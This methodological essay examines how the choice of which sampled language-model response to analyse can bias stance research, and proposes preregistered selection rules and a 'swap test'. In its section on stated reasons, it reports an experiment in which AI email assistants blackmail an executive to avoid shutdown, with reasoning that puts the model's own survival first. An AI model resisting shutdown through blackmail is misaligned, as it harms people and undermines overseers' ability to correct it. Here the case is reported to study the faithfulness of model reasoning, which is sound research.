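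The 34.2 percent figure shows that the part of a response a researcher codes can matter as much as which response they select, but it is not an estimate of how often models contradict themselves on political questions. Sampling more responses would not settle which part to code, because the same mismatch could appear in each one. Explanations were also harder to code than choices. In a sample chosen to be difficult, two people agreed on all 79 choices they could both classify, but on only 54 of 64 explanations.

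## What a close reading of one response can support

A stance code such as "in favour" leaves out most of what a response contains. A close reading also covers the response's reasons, hedging and tone, and any phrases that seem revealing. All of these can differ between responses with the same stance.

### Three responses in favour of nuclear power

Here are three invented responses to the prompt "Should countries build more nuclear power stations?", in the order of generation:

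1. "Yes, on balance. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, and they work when there is no wind or sun. Most countries will struggle to meet their climate targets without them. Waste needs careful handling, but engineers know how to store it."
2. "Probably yes, if the price is right. Many recent projects have run years late and far over budget. A country that builds several reactors to one design may bring the cost down. Otherwise, the money might do more good in wind, solar and storage."
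3. "Yes. A country that imports its gas depends on whoever sells it, while a reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel. Fears about accidents deserve a proper hearing, though, and no town should have to host a plant it has voted against."

A researcher might code them like this:

| | Climate response | Cost response | Security response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | In favour | In favour | In favour |
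| Main theme | Emissions | Construction costs | Dependence on imported fuel |
| Hedge | Waste, treated as a solved problem | The verdict depends on the price | Towns must consent |
| Tone | Confident, technical | Cautious | Firm, but sympathetic to opponents |
| Telling phrase | "engineers know how to store it" | "the money might do more good" | "deserve a proper hearing" |

The researcher could conclude from the climate response alone that the model puts emissions first and treats safety as a matter for engineers. The cost response suggests reluctant support that better figures for wind and solar might overturn, and the security response suggests a concern with national independence and local democracy. Each description fits its text, but a researcher following the rule "always the second of three" would publish an account about cost, which the other two responses never mention.

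A fixed-position rule is still unbiased for a close reading. But a stance code estimates one rate from a response, while a close reading in effect estimates dozens, and some of those estimates will almost certainly be wrong. Suppose a model has five standard arguments for nuclear power, each of which appears in 80 percent of its responses, independently of the others. A single response will leave out at least one of them 67 percent of the time. If the model also has 20 unusual arguments that each appear in 5 percent of responses, a single response will include at least one of those 64 percent of the time. A reader can't tell from one response which arguments are standard and which are unusual, so it is risky to write "the model ignores climate change" after reading only the cost response.

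### How much the reasons vary in practice

Models sometimes repeat a verdict but give a different reason for it. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, models responded to each of 100 scenarios three times, giving a yes-or-no verdict and choosing the ethical framework behind it from six options, such as "utilitarian" and "deontological". The verdicts hardly changed across the three responses, but the chosen framework varied on between 4 and 22 of the scenarios, depending on the configuration. Part of that difference is probably due to having six options instead of two. The models also chose these labels themselves, and in an exploratory check, the accompanying reasoning did not always match the label.

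A model's answers seem to vary more when a question asks for justification than when it asks for facts. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had the model DeepSeek answer the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, each time in a new conversation. The study compared the answers by cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and gives a score near 1 when two lists point the same way. The average similarity was 0.750 for answers to descriptive questions, such as what data the paper used, and 0.551 for answers that had to explain or justify something.

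*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and resemble one another. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the test to 23 models and 13 languages. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for responses from different models and 0.657 for answers written by people. If the reasons a model gives were as similar as its text in general, one response would be a fairly good guide to the rest.

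In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared its responses with responses to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity with a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. The multilingual study's comparison with human answers avoids this objection, because people and models answered the same prompts. But the three nuclear responses share a subject, a verdict and a length, so they could well score as similar even though they give different reasons.

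In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked directly at the reasons models give. They collected 156,240 responses from six open models, all now old, to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They posed each proposition in 420 versions, combining 20 instructions with 21 descriptions of the person whose perspective the model should take. They split the about 70,000 open-ended responses they analysed into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings, keeping support for a proposition separate from opposition to it. They then discarded groups of fewer than ten sentences, very large groups, and groups with no justification.

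This left 584 recurring justifications, called tropes. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical uses. Most of the tropes appeared in responses from at least two models, sometimes in nearly the same words. On social values, 32 tropes appeared whether the prompt described a person on the far left, in the mainstream or on the far right. So a justification found in one response may well be a stock argument that would reappear if the prompt were worded differently, even if the response took a different stance.

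This only partly addresses the concern about reading a single response. The median trope consists of 18 sentences, and each proposition had about 1,100 open-ended responses on average, so a typical trope appeared in less than 2 percent of them. All the tropes together contain 20,597 sentences, so at least 70 percent of the open-ended responses contained none. The true rate of recurrence may be higher, because the clustering can miss paraphrases. The experiment also varied the prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a justification recurs when the prompt stays the same. It shows that stock arguments exist, but a reader still needs other responses to know whether "engineers know how to store it" is one of them.

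The same applies to phrases. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for reading model output closely, contrasts such output with a poem, where a reader can treat every word as the poet's choice. A model's wording is partly a matter of chance, so the tool shows where the model gave its wording a high probability and where another word could have changed the direction of the passage. If a response contains "Fears about accidents deserve a proper hearing", but the model was almost as likely to continue with "are exaggerated" after "accidents", the sentence is weak evidence of a sympathetic attitude towards opponents. Where token probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can look for the same sentiment in the other responses.

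### The case for choosing deliberately

Many qualitative researchers would say that a case, such as one sampled response, can be worth studying even if it doesn't represent the others. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2013), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg argues that a typical case "is often not the richest in information". An unusual case may reveal more about how something works. A single case can also refute a general claim, so one response against nuclear power is enough to show that a model doesn't always support it.

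Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, set out the standard options for political scientists. Four of their seven types carry over easily to responses:

| Type | How the researcher chooses | What the choice can support | What the researcher must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Closest to the general pattern | How the usual argument runs, step by step | The general pattern |
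| Diverse | Two or more responses that cover the range | Which different arguments the model gives | The range |
| Extreme | Furthest from the average on one feature | What that feature looks like when it is pronounced | The average and the spread |
| Deviant | Breaks an otherwise reliable pattern | What the pattern fails to explain | The pattern |

An extreme response is unusual on a single measure, such as the most enthusiastic of 50 responses about nuclear power. A deviant response has a feature that is unusual given its other features. For example, if responses that open with "Yes" nearly always end in favour, one that opens with "Yes" and ends against is deviant. Reading it closely may show how the argument got from "Yes" to the opposite conclusion.

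Seawright and Gerring also explain why they don't simply recommend choosing at random. They drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases, and 500 of five cases, from a population whose true average was 0.5. Both sets were right on average, but the averages of the five-case samples had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for the larger ones. A small random sample can therefore be quite unrepresentative, so a researcher who can study only a few cases may do better to pick them for a purpose.

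That argument is weaker for language models than for countries, because the number of countries is fixed, while a researcher can generate and code a hundred more responses before choosing one to read closely. Random choice also does better in some tests than the argument suggests. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* used simulations to compare nine ways of choosing cases for estimating causal effects. Simple random sampling was among the three that generally performed best, along with choosing diverse cases and choosing influential ones, meaning those that strongly affect an overall statistical result.

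A researcher can deliberately choose a response if they say why they chose it and make no claim about frequency. For example, they could write, "We quote the most critical of 50 responses to show how far the model's criticism of nuclear power can go." The same quotation would not support "The model is highly critical of nuclear power", which implies that such criticism is typical. Averages based on such picks would have the bias calculated earlier for extreme responses. Seawright and Gerring likewise consider it a mistake to treat an extreme case as representative, and defend using one only if the researcher compares it with ordinary cases.

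### Why "typical" needs the other responses

Every entry in the last column of the table is about responses other than the one selected. Seawright and Gerring say that researchers who know little or nothing about the wider population cannot use their methods. Flyvbjerg's study of city planning in Aalborg, Denmark, shows how easily a case can be mislabeled. He chose Aalborg as a critical case, reasoning that if rational planning was weak there, it would be weak anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the city's Chamber of Industry and Commerce was much more powerful than its equivalents elsewhere, which made Aalborg an extreme case. He could not have learned this by studying Aalborg alone, however closely.

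Three responses are seldom enough to show what is typical. Suppose a model has four possible main reasons for supporting nuclear power and is equally likely to lead with any of them, so none is typical. In 62.5 percent of sets of three responses, at least two will still share a main reason, and a researcher could easily mistake that reason for the model's usual one.

Establishing that a response is extreme is just as hard. Seawright and Gerring measure how extreme a case is by its distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation. With three responses, this score can never exceed 2/√3, or about 1.15, however far one response is from the others, because that response also increases the standard deviation. The third response gets the same score whether the three values are 0, 0 and 3 or 0, 0 and 100. With 30 responses the limit is about 5.3, so an outlier can score much higher.

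A response can also be typical in one respect and unusual in another. If the most common stance, main reason, hedge and tone each appear independently in 60 percent of responses, only about 13 percent of responses have all four. Researchers who call a response typical therefore need to say in which respects. Seawright and Gerring suggest that researchers can choose at random among responses that are about equally typical, which would stop them from quietly picking the best written one.

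Researchers who want the range of arguments instead of the typical one need a rule for when to stop reading. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes the usual approach in interview studies, which is to collect a few cases, analyse them, look for variants that are still missing, and continue until nothing new and relevant appears. This point is called saturation. An argument that appears in 20 percent of responses will be missing from a sample of three about half the time. A researcher would need 14 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

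Judging what is typical also takes human work. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of tools for comparing many outputs, users wanted to know the average output, the spread and the outliers, but had no shared way of measuring these in text. They judged by looking, and felt they needed anywhere from a handful to hundreds of outputs.

### The Guardian's GPT-3 essay

In September 2020, The Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, generated the text, a first-person assurance to readers that AI would not harm them. *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that the student Liam Porr generated eight essays because GPT-3's quality varied, and that the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan then combined the parts she found most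 thought-provoking.

A note below the article disclosed that it had been edited together from eight essays, but the newspaper did not publish the originals or show what it had changed. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) collected critics' reactions the same day. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the software organisation Mozilla, said the eight unedited essays would have been more interesting.

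Part of Fontanella-Khan's defence was the argument for diverse cases. She told Tobitt that the essays differed in style and in their lines of argument, and that printing only one would have hidden this. She also described the result as "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". That claim is more modest than the headline because it covers only the best outputs.

The published article was spliced from parts of eight essays rather than selected from among them, so it can't show that GPT-3 could have written it as a single response. Individual passages show at most that the model could write similar passages, and even that is uncertain when readers can't see the edits. Fontanella-Khan noticed that the model was sometimes cheeky and sometimes earnest. Splicing made differences between responses look like changes of mood in a single author. The newspaper later released one of the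 essays in full, which let readers compare the article with one source but still didn't show how the eight essays differed.

Even unedited, the article would not have been evidence of the model's stance, because the prompt specified the stance. It included an instruction to focus on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and an opening that contained "I am here to convince you not to worry." Porr explained that GPT-3 did not have its own opinion but found words that tended to go with the prompt. Even if all eight essays had been reassuring, they would have shown only that GPT-3 followed its instructions. A study of its stance would have needed a prompt that left the answer open.

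### Stated reasons and what drives a decision

A researcher can study the reasons in a response as arguments that a user will read. For example, the researcher can report that a response supports nuclear power and cites imported gas. A single response is weak evidence for the causal claim that the model supports nuclear power because of imported gas, even if the response includes the model's written reasoning.

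Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its decision. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The résumé stayed the same while the candidate's name suggested a Black or white man or woman. The experiment had five steps:

1. They ran every prompt 100 times to find those where the decision varied, and kept eight. On average, 46.3 percent of the decisions on these were "yes".
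2. For each résumé and type of name, they generated 500 chains of reasoning, each ending in a decision.
3. They restarted every chain from each of its sentences, had the model write one new continuation, and recorded the new decision.
4. For each résumé, they sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning.
5. For each group, they compared the share of "yes" decisions when the model continued from just after such a sentence with the share when it continued from just before it. The average difference is the group's effect.

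One continuation per sentence gives little information about that sentence, but averaging over a group of sentences gives a usable estimate. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed most strongly towards "no". Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often hurt the candidate too.

Of the chains that contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", 99 percent ended in "no", but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. It reveals hardly anything about how the model reached that decision, though a close reader might well quote it because it states the decision most plainly.

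The model's reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but Macar and colleagues found that it used some sentences more often for one group than the other when they compared Black women with white men. The sentences more common for Black women tended to make an interview more likely, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Someone who read one chain of thought would find ordinary remarks about experience and seniority. They could see the name's influence only by comparing how often each remark appears across many chains.

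In another experiment, an AI email assistant learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some of the chains that led to blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a confession of motive. Macar and colleagues took 20 such chains from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Because a model can restate an idea later, they also kept resampling until nothing similar reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

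Macar and colleagues call this suggestive, since the text may not reflect everything that happens inside a model. Their experiments cover a few specific prompts, and they chose Qwen3-8B for the résumé test because its decisions varied. The method has little to measure when a model always decides the same way. Researchers must also be able to restart a chain partway through, which they can't do when a provider hides the reasoning.

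Asking a model for its reasons can change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models in an experiment on affordable housing. When the prompt asked for a rationale before the answer, between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed. The explanation also may not match the choice, as Gan and colleagues found. A researcher who adds "explain your reasoning first" to a stance question to get text for a close reading may therefore get a different stance than the plain question would have produced.

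## What published studies disclose

How much these biases matter depends on which selection rules researchers use, and most published studies don't report them. The best count comes from *Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies* (Suh, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 159 studies of how well language models perform medical tasks. The studies appeared in highly ranked clinical journals between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2024. The review recorded how many times each study sent a query and what it did with multiple results.

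| What the study reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the number of attempts | 134 |
| Several attempts, but not how it used them | 1 |
| A single attempt | 1 |
| Several attempts, of which it analysed an individual one, such as the first | 17 |
| Several attempts, which it averaged | 3 |
| Several attempts, with a query counted as correct if any attempt was | 2 |
| Several attempts, with the majority answer counted | 1 |

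In the review, 84.3 percent of the studies didn't report the number of attempts. Of the 23 that repeated their queries and named a rule, 17 analysed an individual attempt. The review doesn't separate first attempts from second ones, or positions fixed in advance from those chosen after reading, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 used a fixed-position rule. Only 20 studies analysed how well repeated responses agreed.

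Many of the 134 studies that don't report how many responses they used per query may have sent each query only once, which would make their results noisy but not biased by selection. Others may have sent a query several times and kept the response they liked best. Readers can't tell which happened, so the share of the 159 studies that analysed just one response per query could be anywhere from 11 percent (the 18 that report doing so) to 96 percent (all except the six that used several).

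These studies measured accuracy, so the figures don't show what stance researchers do. When a study doesn't report how it chose among responses, its results may be even harder to interpret if it measured stance. If a medical study counts a query as correct when any attempt is correct, the score can only go up, and a reader who suspects this knows which way to adjust. Because a stance has no right answer, a researcher could record "in favour" if any response is in favour, or "against" if any response is against. These rules push the result in opposite directions, so a reader who doesn't know which one was used can't tell which way the result might be skewed.

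### Later reviews

Researchers have since drawn up reporting checklists for such studies. One is MI-CLEAR-LLM, which sets out the minimum that healthcare studies should report when they test a model's accuracy. Its six items cover the model, how the researchers handled variation between responses, the wording of the prompts, how the researchers entered them, how they tested them, and whether the test data were independent of the model's training.

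Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, applied this checklist to the same 159 studies. They took the figures on repeated queries from the earlier review, so these are not a second count. They report that only 54 studies stated whether each query had its own chat session, and 81 gave the query dates. Without these details, a reader can't judge whether repeated responses were exchangeable. The checklist came out in September 2024, after all 159 studies, so the low figures don't mean that researchers ignored it.

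*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review, covering radiology up to the end of 2024. It found that 56 of 246 studies (23 percent) gave the number of attempts. Of those 56, 51 had repeated their queries, and 42 of the 51 explained how they combined the results. The other five reported asking once. Researchers who repeat a query have more reason to mention it than those who don't, so single queries were probably common among the studies that gave no number.

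The radiology studies closest to stance research are the 36 that asked models questions or requested recommendations. Ten of them repeated their queries, and two mentioned the temperature.

Reporting did not improve after another checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, appeared in July 2024. The share of studies that gave the number of attempts fell from 27 to 18 percent, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The share that provided full prompts fell from 52 to 30 percent, which chance is less likely to explain. But the review covers only five months after the checklist, and researchers had probably submitted many of the articles from those months before the checklist came out. Chong Hyun Suh co-wrote all three reviews and the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, so the reviews are not independent assessments.

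### Political and moral studies

The closest equivalent in political research is a much smaller review by Röttger and colleagues, covering 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test. They found that eight did not report settings such as the temperature. Judging from the descriptions, six of those eight very likely sent each prompt only once at a temperature above zero. The review ends in February 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

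Fujimoto and Takemoto report in their appendix that they sent each prompt 20 times and used the most common valid answer, choosing the most biased one if there was a tie. Both rules could affect the result. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, 20 responses will tie about 18 percent of the time, and the tie-break raises the chance of recording the more biased answer from 50 to 59 percent.

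Rozado repeated each prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an answer at random if it never did. A model that refused every time would therefore still be recorded as answering every question. Readers can identify this problem only because Rozado disclosed the procedure.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for studies of moral judgement, or a study that analysed the second of three responses. It is less clear whether anyone has counted selection rules in discourse analysis, or applied several rules to the same stance responses and compared the conclusions.

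Some recent studies disclose a good deal about their sampling, though these few examples can't show how common that is. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) averaged ten independent queries per question for most of its models. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), which tests whether models adapt to a user's stated opinion, sent each of 160 prompts to six models ten times. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) collected 10 or 20 responses to each version of its moral scenarios at temperature 1. It excluded refusals and reported that they made up 1.29 percent of the planned responses. So few exclusions can't have moved an overall percentage very far, though they could matter more for a single model or language.

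A study can also keep one response and measure how much that choice matters. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had a model answer survey questions as 1,000 different people, with one response for each combination of persona, question and experimental condition. In a separate check, independent repeated calls gave exactly the same answer 70.5 percent of the time. Much of the variation should average out across 1,000 personas, but it would be unsafe to interpret one persona's answer to one question.

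Similarly, Amayuelas and colleagues state that their data on political neutrality across languages don't support claims about a single combination of model, language and topic. When they regenerated passages from five of their models at temperature zero, the overall pattern across languages and topics hardly changed (correlation of 0.967). In another check, the correlation for individual combinations was only 0.398.

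Researchers can be equally open about choosing responses by their content. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) studied how child safety experts judge chatbots. The researchers sent each of 12 prompts one to five times to LMArena, a site that returns responses from two randomly assigned models. They then picked two responses that differed in ways such as length, whether the model refused, and whether it recommended seeking support in the real world. Pairs chosen this way will usually contrast more than random pairs, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots refuse. The researchers used them in interviews, where a clear contrast gives the experts something to discuss.

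### Openly keeping a single response

Two medical papers from 2026 report keeping one response to each question. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions to five chatbots in January 2026. They started a new chat for every question, kept the first complete response and did not generate others to measure variation. They decided beforehand to keep refusals and give them the lowest possible score, and to resend a prompt only if a technical error produced no answer.

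For *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT ten questions about curvature of the spine in April 2024, entering each question once per version. They acknowledge that "repeated sampling would be required to estimate typical response behavior".

Vu-Han and colleagues wanted "to emulate a typical patient inquiry", and Wang and colleagues similarly entered their questions without rewording or added context to simulate novice users. This is a good argument for analysing single, unselected responses instead of a majority answer or the best of several, because a patient who asks once sees only one response.

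It is a weaker argument for collecting only one response. A thousand patients who ask the same question can get a thousand different responses, and a researcher who asks once sees only what one of them might have seen. If one response in ten contained a dangerous error, that researcher would miss it nine times out of ten.

Disclosing that there was only one response per question doesn't remove this limit, and how much it matters depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues compared the chatbots across all 20 questions and found significant differences on all ten measures of quality and readability. One response per question can support that comparison, because sampling variation partly averages out over 20 questions and the statistical test accounts for the remaining uncertainty. But one response can't show that a particular chatbot usually gives poor advice on a single topic, such as a fever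 during treatment that suppresses the immune system.

Vu-Han and colleagues comment on individual responses, noting, for example, that neither version of ChatGPT described scoliosis as three-dimensional. If each version mentioned this in half of its responses (an invented figure), both would still omit it in a quarter of response pairs. Comparable responses may be impossible to collect later, because providers replace the models behind their chat products.

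In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) generated five responses from each of six models to each of 12 moral scenarios. They used only the first response in each set because the responses were "largely self-similar", but they published all five. Average similarity scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 across models, where 1 means very similar in meaning. The lower scores leave room for real differences in moral reasoning, which readers can look for in the published responses.

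The same experiment selected human answers differently. Kilov and colleagues chose the best of the four to six human answers to each scenario. They looked for substantive moral points and, where several answers qualified, chose the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The models' first responses were therefore compared with unusually good human answers.

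In this experiment, 590 people compared the responses in pairs, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five measures. That result is more impressive because the selection favoured the humans. For the same reason, if the models had done worse, the experiment could not have shown that they reason less well than ordinary people. Readers can work this out because the paper explains both rules.

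### How an undisclosed choice can favour a result

Peng and Yang (2025) write in *Recalibrating the Compass* that many studies using models to simulate survey respondents generate one response per prompt or report only the most "plausible" one, which they say introduces "subjective selection bias". They don't count how many studies do either. Only the second practice introduces this bias, because a researcher is likely to judge plausibility by what they already expect the model to say.

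This can happen without any intention to mislead. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer for or against on each of ten policy questions, and two researchers share 30 responses, three per question. One thinks the model supports these policies, regards responses against them as flukes, and picks a response in favour whenever there is one. That researcher will report support on 8.75 of the ten questions on average. The other thinks the model opposes the policies, picks a response against whenever there is one, and will report support on an average of 1.25.

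A much weaker preference also has an effect. Suppose a researcher generates one response per question. When a response isn't what they expected, half the time they assume something went wrong and generate a replacement. With the same evenly split model, the response they keep will match their expectation 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. They may sincerely report that they analysed one response per question, since that is how many they kept.

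*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares adjusting prompts with p-hacking, in which researchers vary their data or statistical tests until a result becomes significant. It warns that adjusting prompts "may subconsciously encourage selective data manipulation" and proposes the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Researchers can also be selective by resending the same prompt and choosing among the responses, which is harder to detect. If a study publishes its prompt, others can test whether different wordings change the result, but they can't tell from the prompt how many times it was sent.

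*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers wrong conclusions that researchers reach when they use models to label texts. It distinguishes the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion from feasibility, which means that at least one reasonable set-up would produce a particular wrong conclusion. The two researchers with the same 30 responses illustrate feasibility, because they could assemble 59,049 (3¹⁰) different sets of ten and could probably find some to support almost any claim about the model's overall leaning. The risk depends on how researchers actually choose. The paper stresses that even well-intentioned researchers face it, because they have to choose some set-up and often have little guidance on which is best.

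Reasonable choices can change a study's conclusion, though the direct evidence for this concerns choices other than which response to keep. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reanalysed a published study that had used a model to simulate survey respondents. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, wide enough for a researcher to argue either that simulated respondents work well or that they don't. Cummins lists making one call or several among the decisions researchers face, but the tests varied such things as the model, the temperature and the amount of demographic information.

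No one knows how often researchers select responses this way. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe 44 practices that can distort results in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, including trying many prompts and reporting only the best completion. They say they have not measured how common these practices are because they are hard to detect systematically. A reviewer would usually need the discarded responses to detect selection, and a researcher who clicks "regenerate" in a chat window may not have kept them.

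## How to make a selection rule transparent and test it

Researchers can avoid most of the problems described so far by choosing the selection rule before they generate responses and keeping every response. Readers can then check whether the conclusion depends on the rule.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim. "A user who asks one of these questions will usually get a supportive response" needs different evidence from "The model can argue in favour".
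2. Fix the prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the selection rule and the coding scheme, and put them in a dated public file before generating responses for the study.
3. Send each request in a new conversation with account memory off. Shuffle the list of requests and send them close together in time.
4. Log the exact model version, date, time, settings, system instructions and attempt number for every request, and save the raw output.
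5. Keep refusals and badly formatted responses as results. Resend a request only after a technical failure.
6. Code every response, including those the rule will set aside, without knowing its position.
7. Apply the selection rule, then test whether another choice of responses would have changed the conclusion.
8. Publish all the responses with their codes and logs.

Step 2 is a form of preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including how many responses to collect per condition, how to treat refusals, when to retry and how to combine runs. Researchers could still try many versions and register only the one that worked, so Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and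 models they tried beforehand. They can lie in their answer, but a dated record makes lying riskier.

*A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to share their materials and explain how they dealt with randomness, but treats preregistration as optional. Researchers who use a fixed-position rule, such as always taking the second response, still have a good reason to preregister it. Readers can check almost everything else from the published responses, but not whether the researcher chose the position before reading them.

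The rule should also cover details that look merely technical. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to list the structural parts of various prompts and checked whether repeated calls returned the same list. Sarkar had measured some combinations of prompt and model in more than one round, so needed a rule for choosing a round. Choosing the round with the larger budget gave perfect agreement for 27.6 percent of combinations, and choosing the earliest round gave 20.5 percent. Both rules are defensible, but Sarkar had used the earliest round without recording that rule.

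A rule that selects "the second response" also needs to define "second." Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, sent their requests in batches, so their run numbers were only labels and the provider may have processed the requests in any order. A rule based on such labels is still a fixed-position rule, as long as the researcher assigned the labels in advance.

Step 5 requires a reason for every missing response. In Tian (2026), *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, seven models rated humans and AI systems on a seven-point scale, with responses limited to 12 tokens. Overall, 13.7 percent of responses were unusable, but the share ranged from 0.1 percent for one Llama model to 48.8 percent for Mixtral. Two other models, which write out their reasoning before answering, returned almost nothing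 under that limit. Sarkar withdrew a claim that two model families were inaccessible, because a 60-second time limit in the software was the most likely explanation. A researcher who counted such failures as refusals would be measuring the software settings. Abdurahman and colleagues also recommend checking whether exclusions are related to the outcome, which in a stance study means checking whether responses expressing one stance fail the format check more often than those expressing another.

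In step 6, a script can hide the responses' positions from the coders by giving each response a random label, shuffling the responses and storing their positions in a separate file. Otherwise, a coder who knows that only the second response counts may judge borderline cases differently in that position. If a model does the coding, the researcher should keep its version and instructions fixed, and compare a sample of its codes with a person's. The researcher should also publish the instructions, because *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers often overlook or fail to report how they extracted a definite answer from free text.

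Using a model to analyse the coded data adds another source of variation. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models write code to analyse Canadian government appointments, ten times for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature. Most runs showed no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. They recommend repeating such an analysis and showing the distribution of results. In a stance study, the researcher can avoid this variation by using a short script that they have checked.

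Publishing every response matters because it may be impossible to generate comparable ones later. Four of Sarkar's eight models had disappeared from the service within ten weeks of the measurements. The service that Tian used in June 2026 had retired all seven models by 26 August. Their weights were public, so Tian could run the same models elsewhere in September. The average differences between human and AI ratings for each attribute correlated at 0.98 with those from June. A closed model can't be rerun once its provider retires it, so only the saved responses can be checked.

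### The swap test

The swap test asks what the study would have found if the researcher had kept different responses. Suppose a researcher sends a model twelve prompts about assisted dying, each describing a different kind of case, and collects three responses to each. The registered rule is to analyse the second. After coding all 36 responses as supportive or not, the researcher has these invented results:

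| Supportive responses out of three | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 |

The first response is supportive for 8 of the 12 prompts, the second for 6, and the third for 9. In total, 23 of the 36 responses are supportive, or 64 percent.

The first check is whether a response's position affected its stance, since the second responses look less supportive than the others. Only the five prompts with mixed responses matter here. If position has no effect, the odd one out is equally likely to come first, second or third, which gives 3⁵, or 243, equally likely arrangements. In 96 of them (40 percent), the totals for the three positions are at least as uneven as 8, 6 and 9, measured by their squared differences from the average. The low second total could therefore easily be due to chance, but a test based on five mixed prompts would detect only a very large effect.

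Next, the researcher considers every way of keeping one response per prompt. There are three choices for each of twelve prompts, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible selections. Nobody has to list them. Five prompts are supportive in every selection and two in none. Three of the others are supportive in two thirds of selections, and the remaining two in one third. Combining these probabilities gives the whole distribution:

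| Prompts counted as supportive | Share of all selections |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 11.5% |
| 7 | 30.0% |
| 8 | 35.4% |
| 9 | 18.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% |

The count ranges from 5 to 10. The "all three" rule gives 5, the majority rule gives 8, and the "any of the three" rule gives 10. For a larger study, a script can estimate the distribution from 10,000 random selections instead of calculating it exactly.

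The researcher can now compare possible conclusions:

| Conclusion | First response | Second | Third | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response is supportive for at least five prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| The response is not supportive for at least two prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| The response is supportive for more than half the prompts | Yes | No | Yes | 87% |
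| The response is supportive for at least two thirds of the prompts | Yes | No | Yes | 57% |

The first two conclusions still hold. The third holds in most selections but not in the one the researcher registered, so the researcher should report that it depends on which responses they keep. Switching to the first or third response at this point would turn the fixed-position rule into a content-dependent one. The choice of response also affects the code for five of the twelve prompts.

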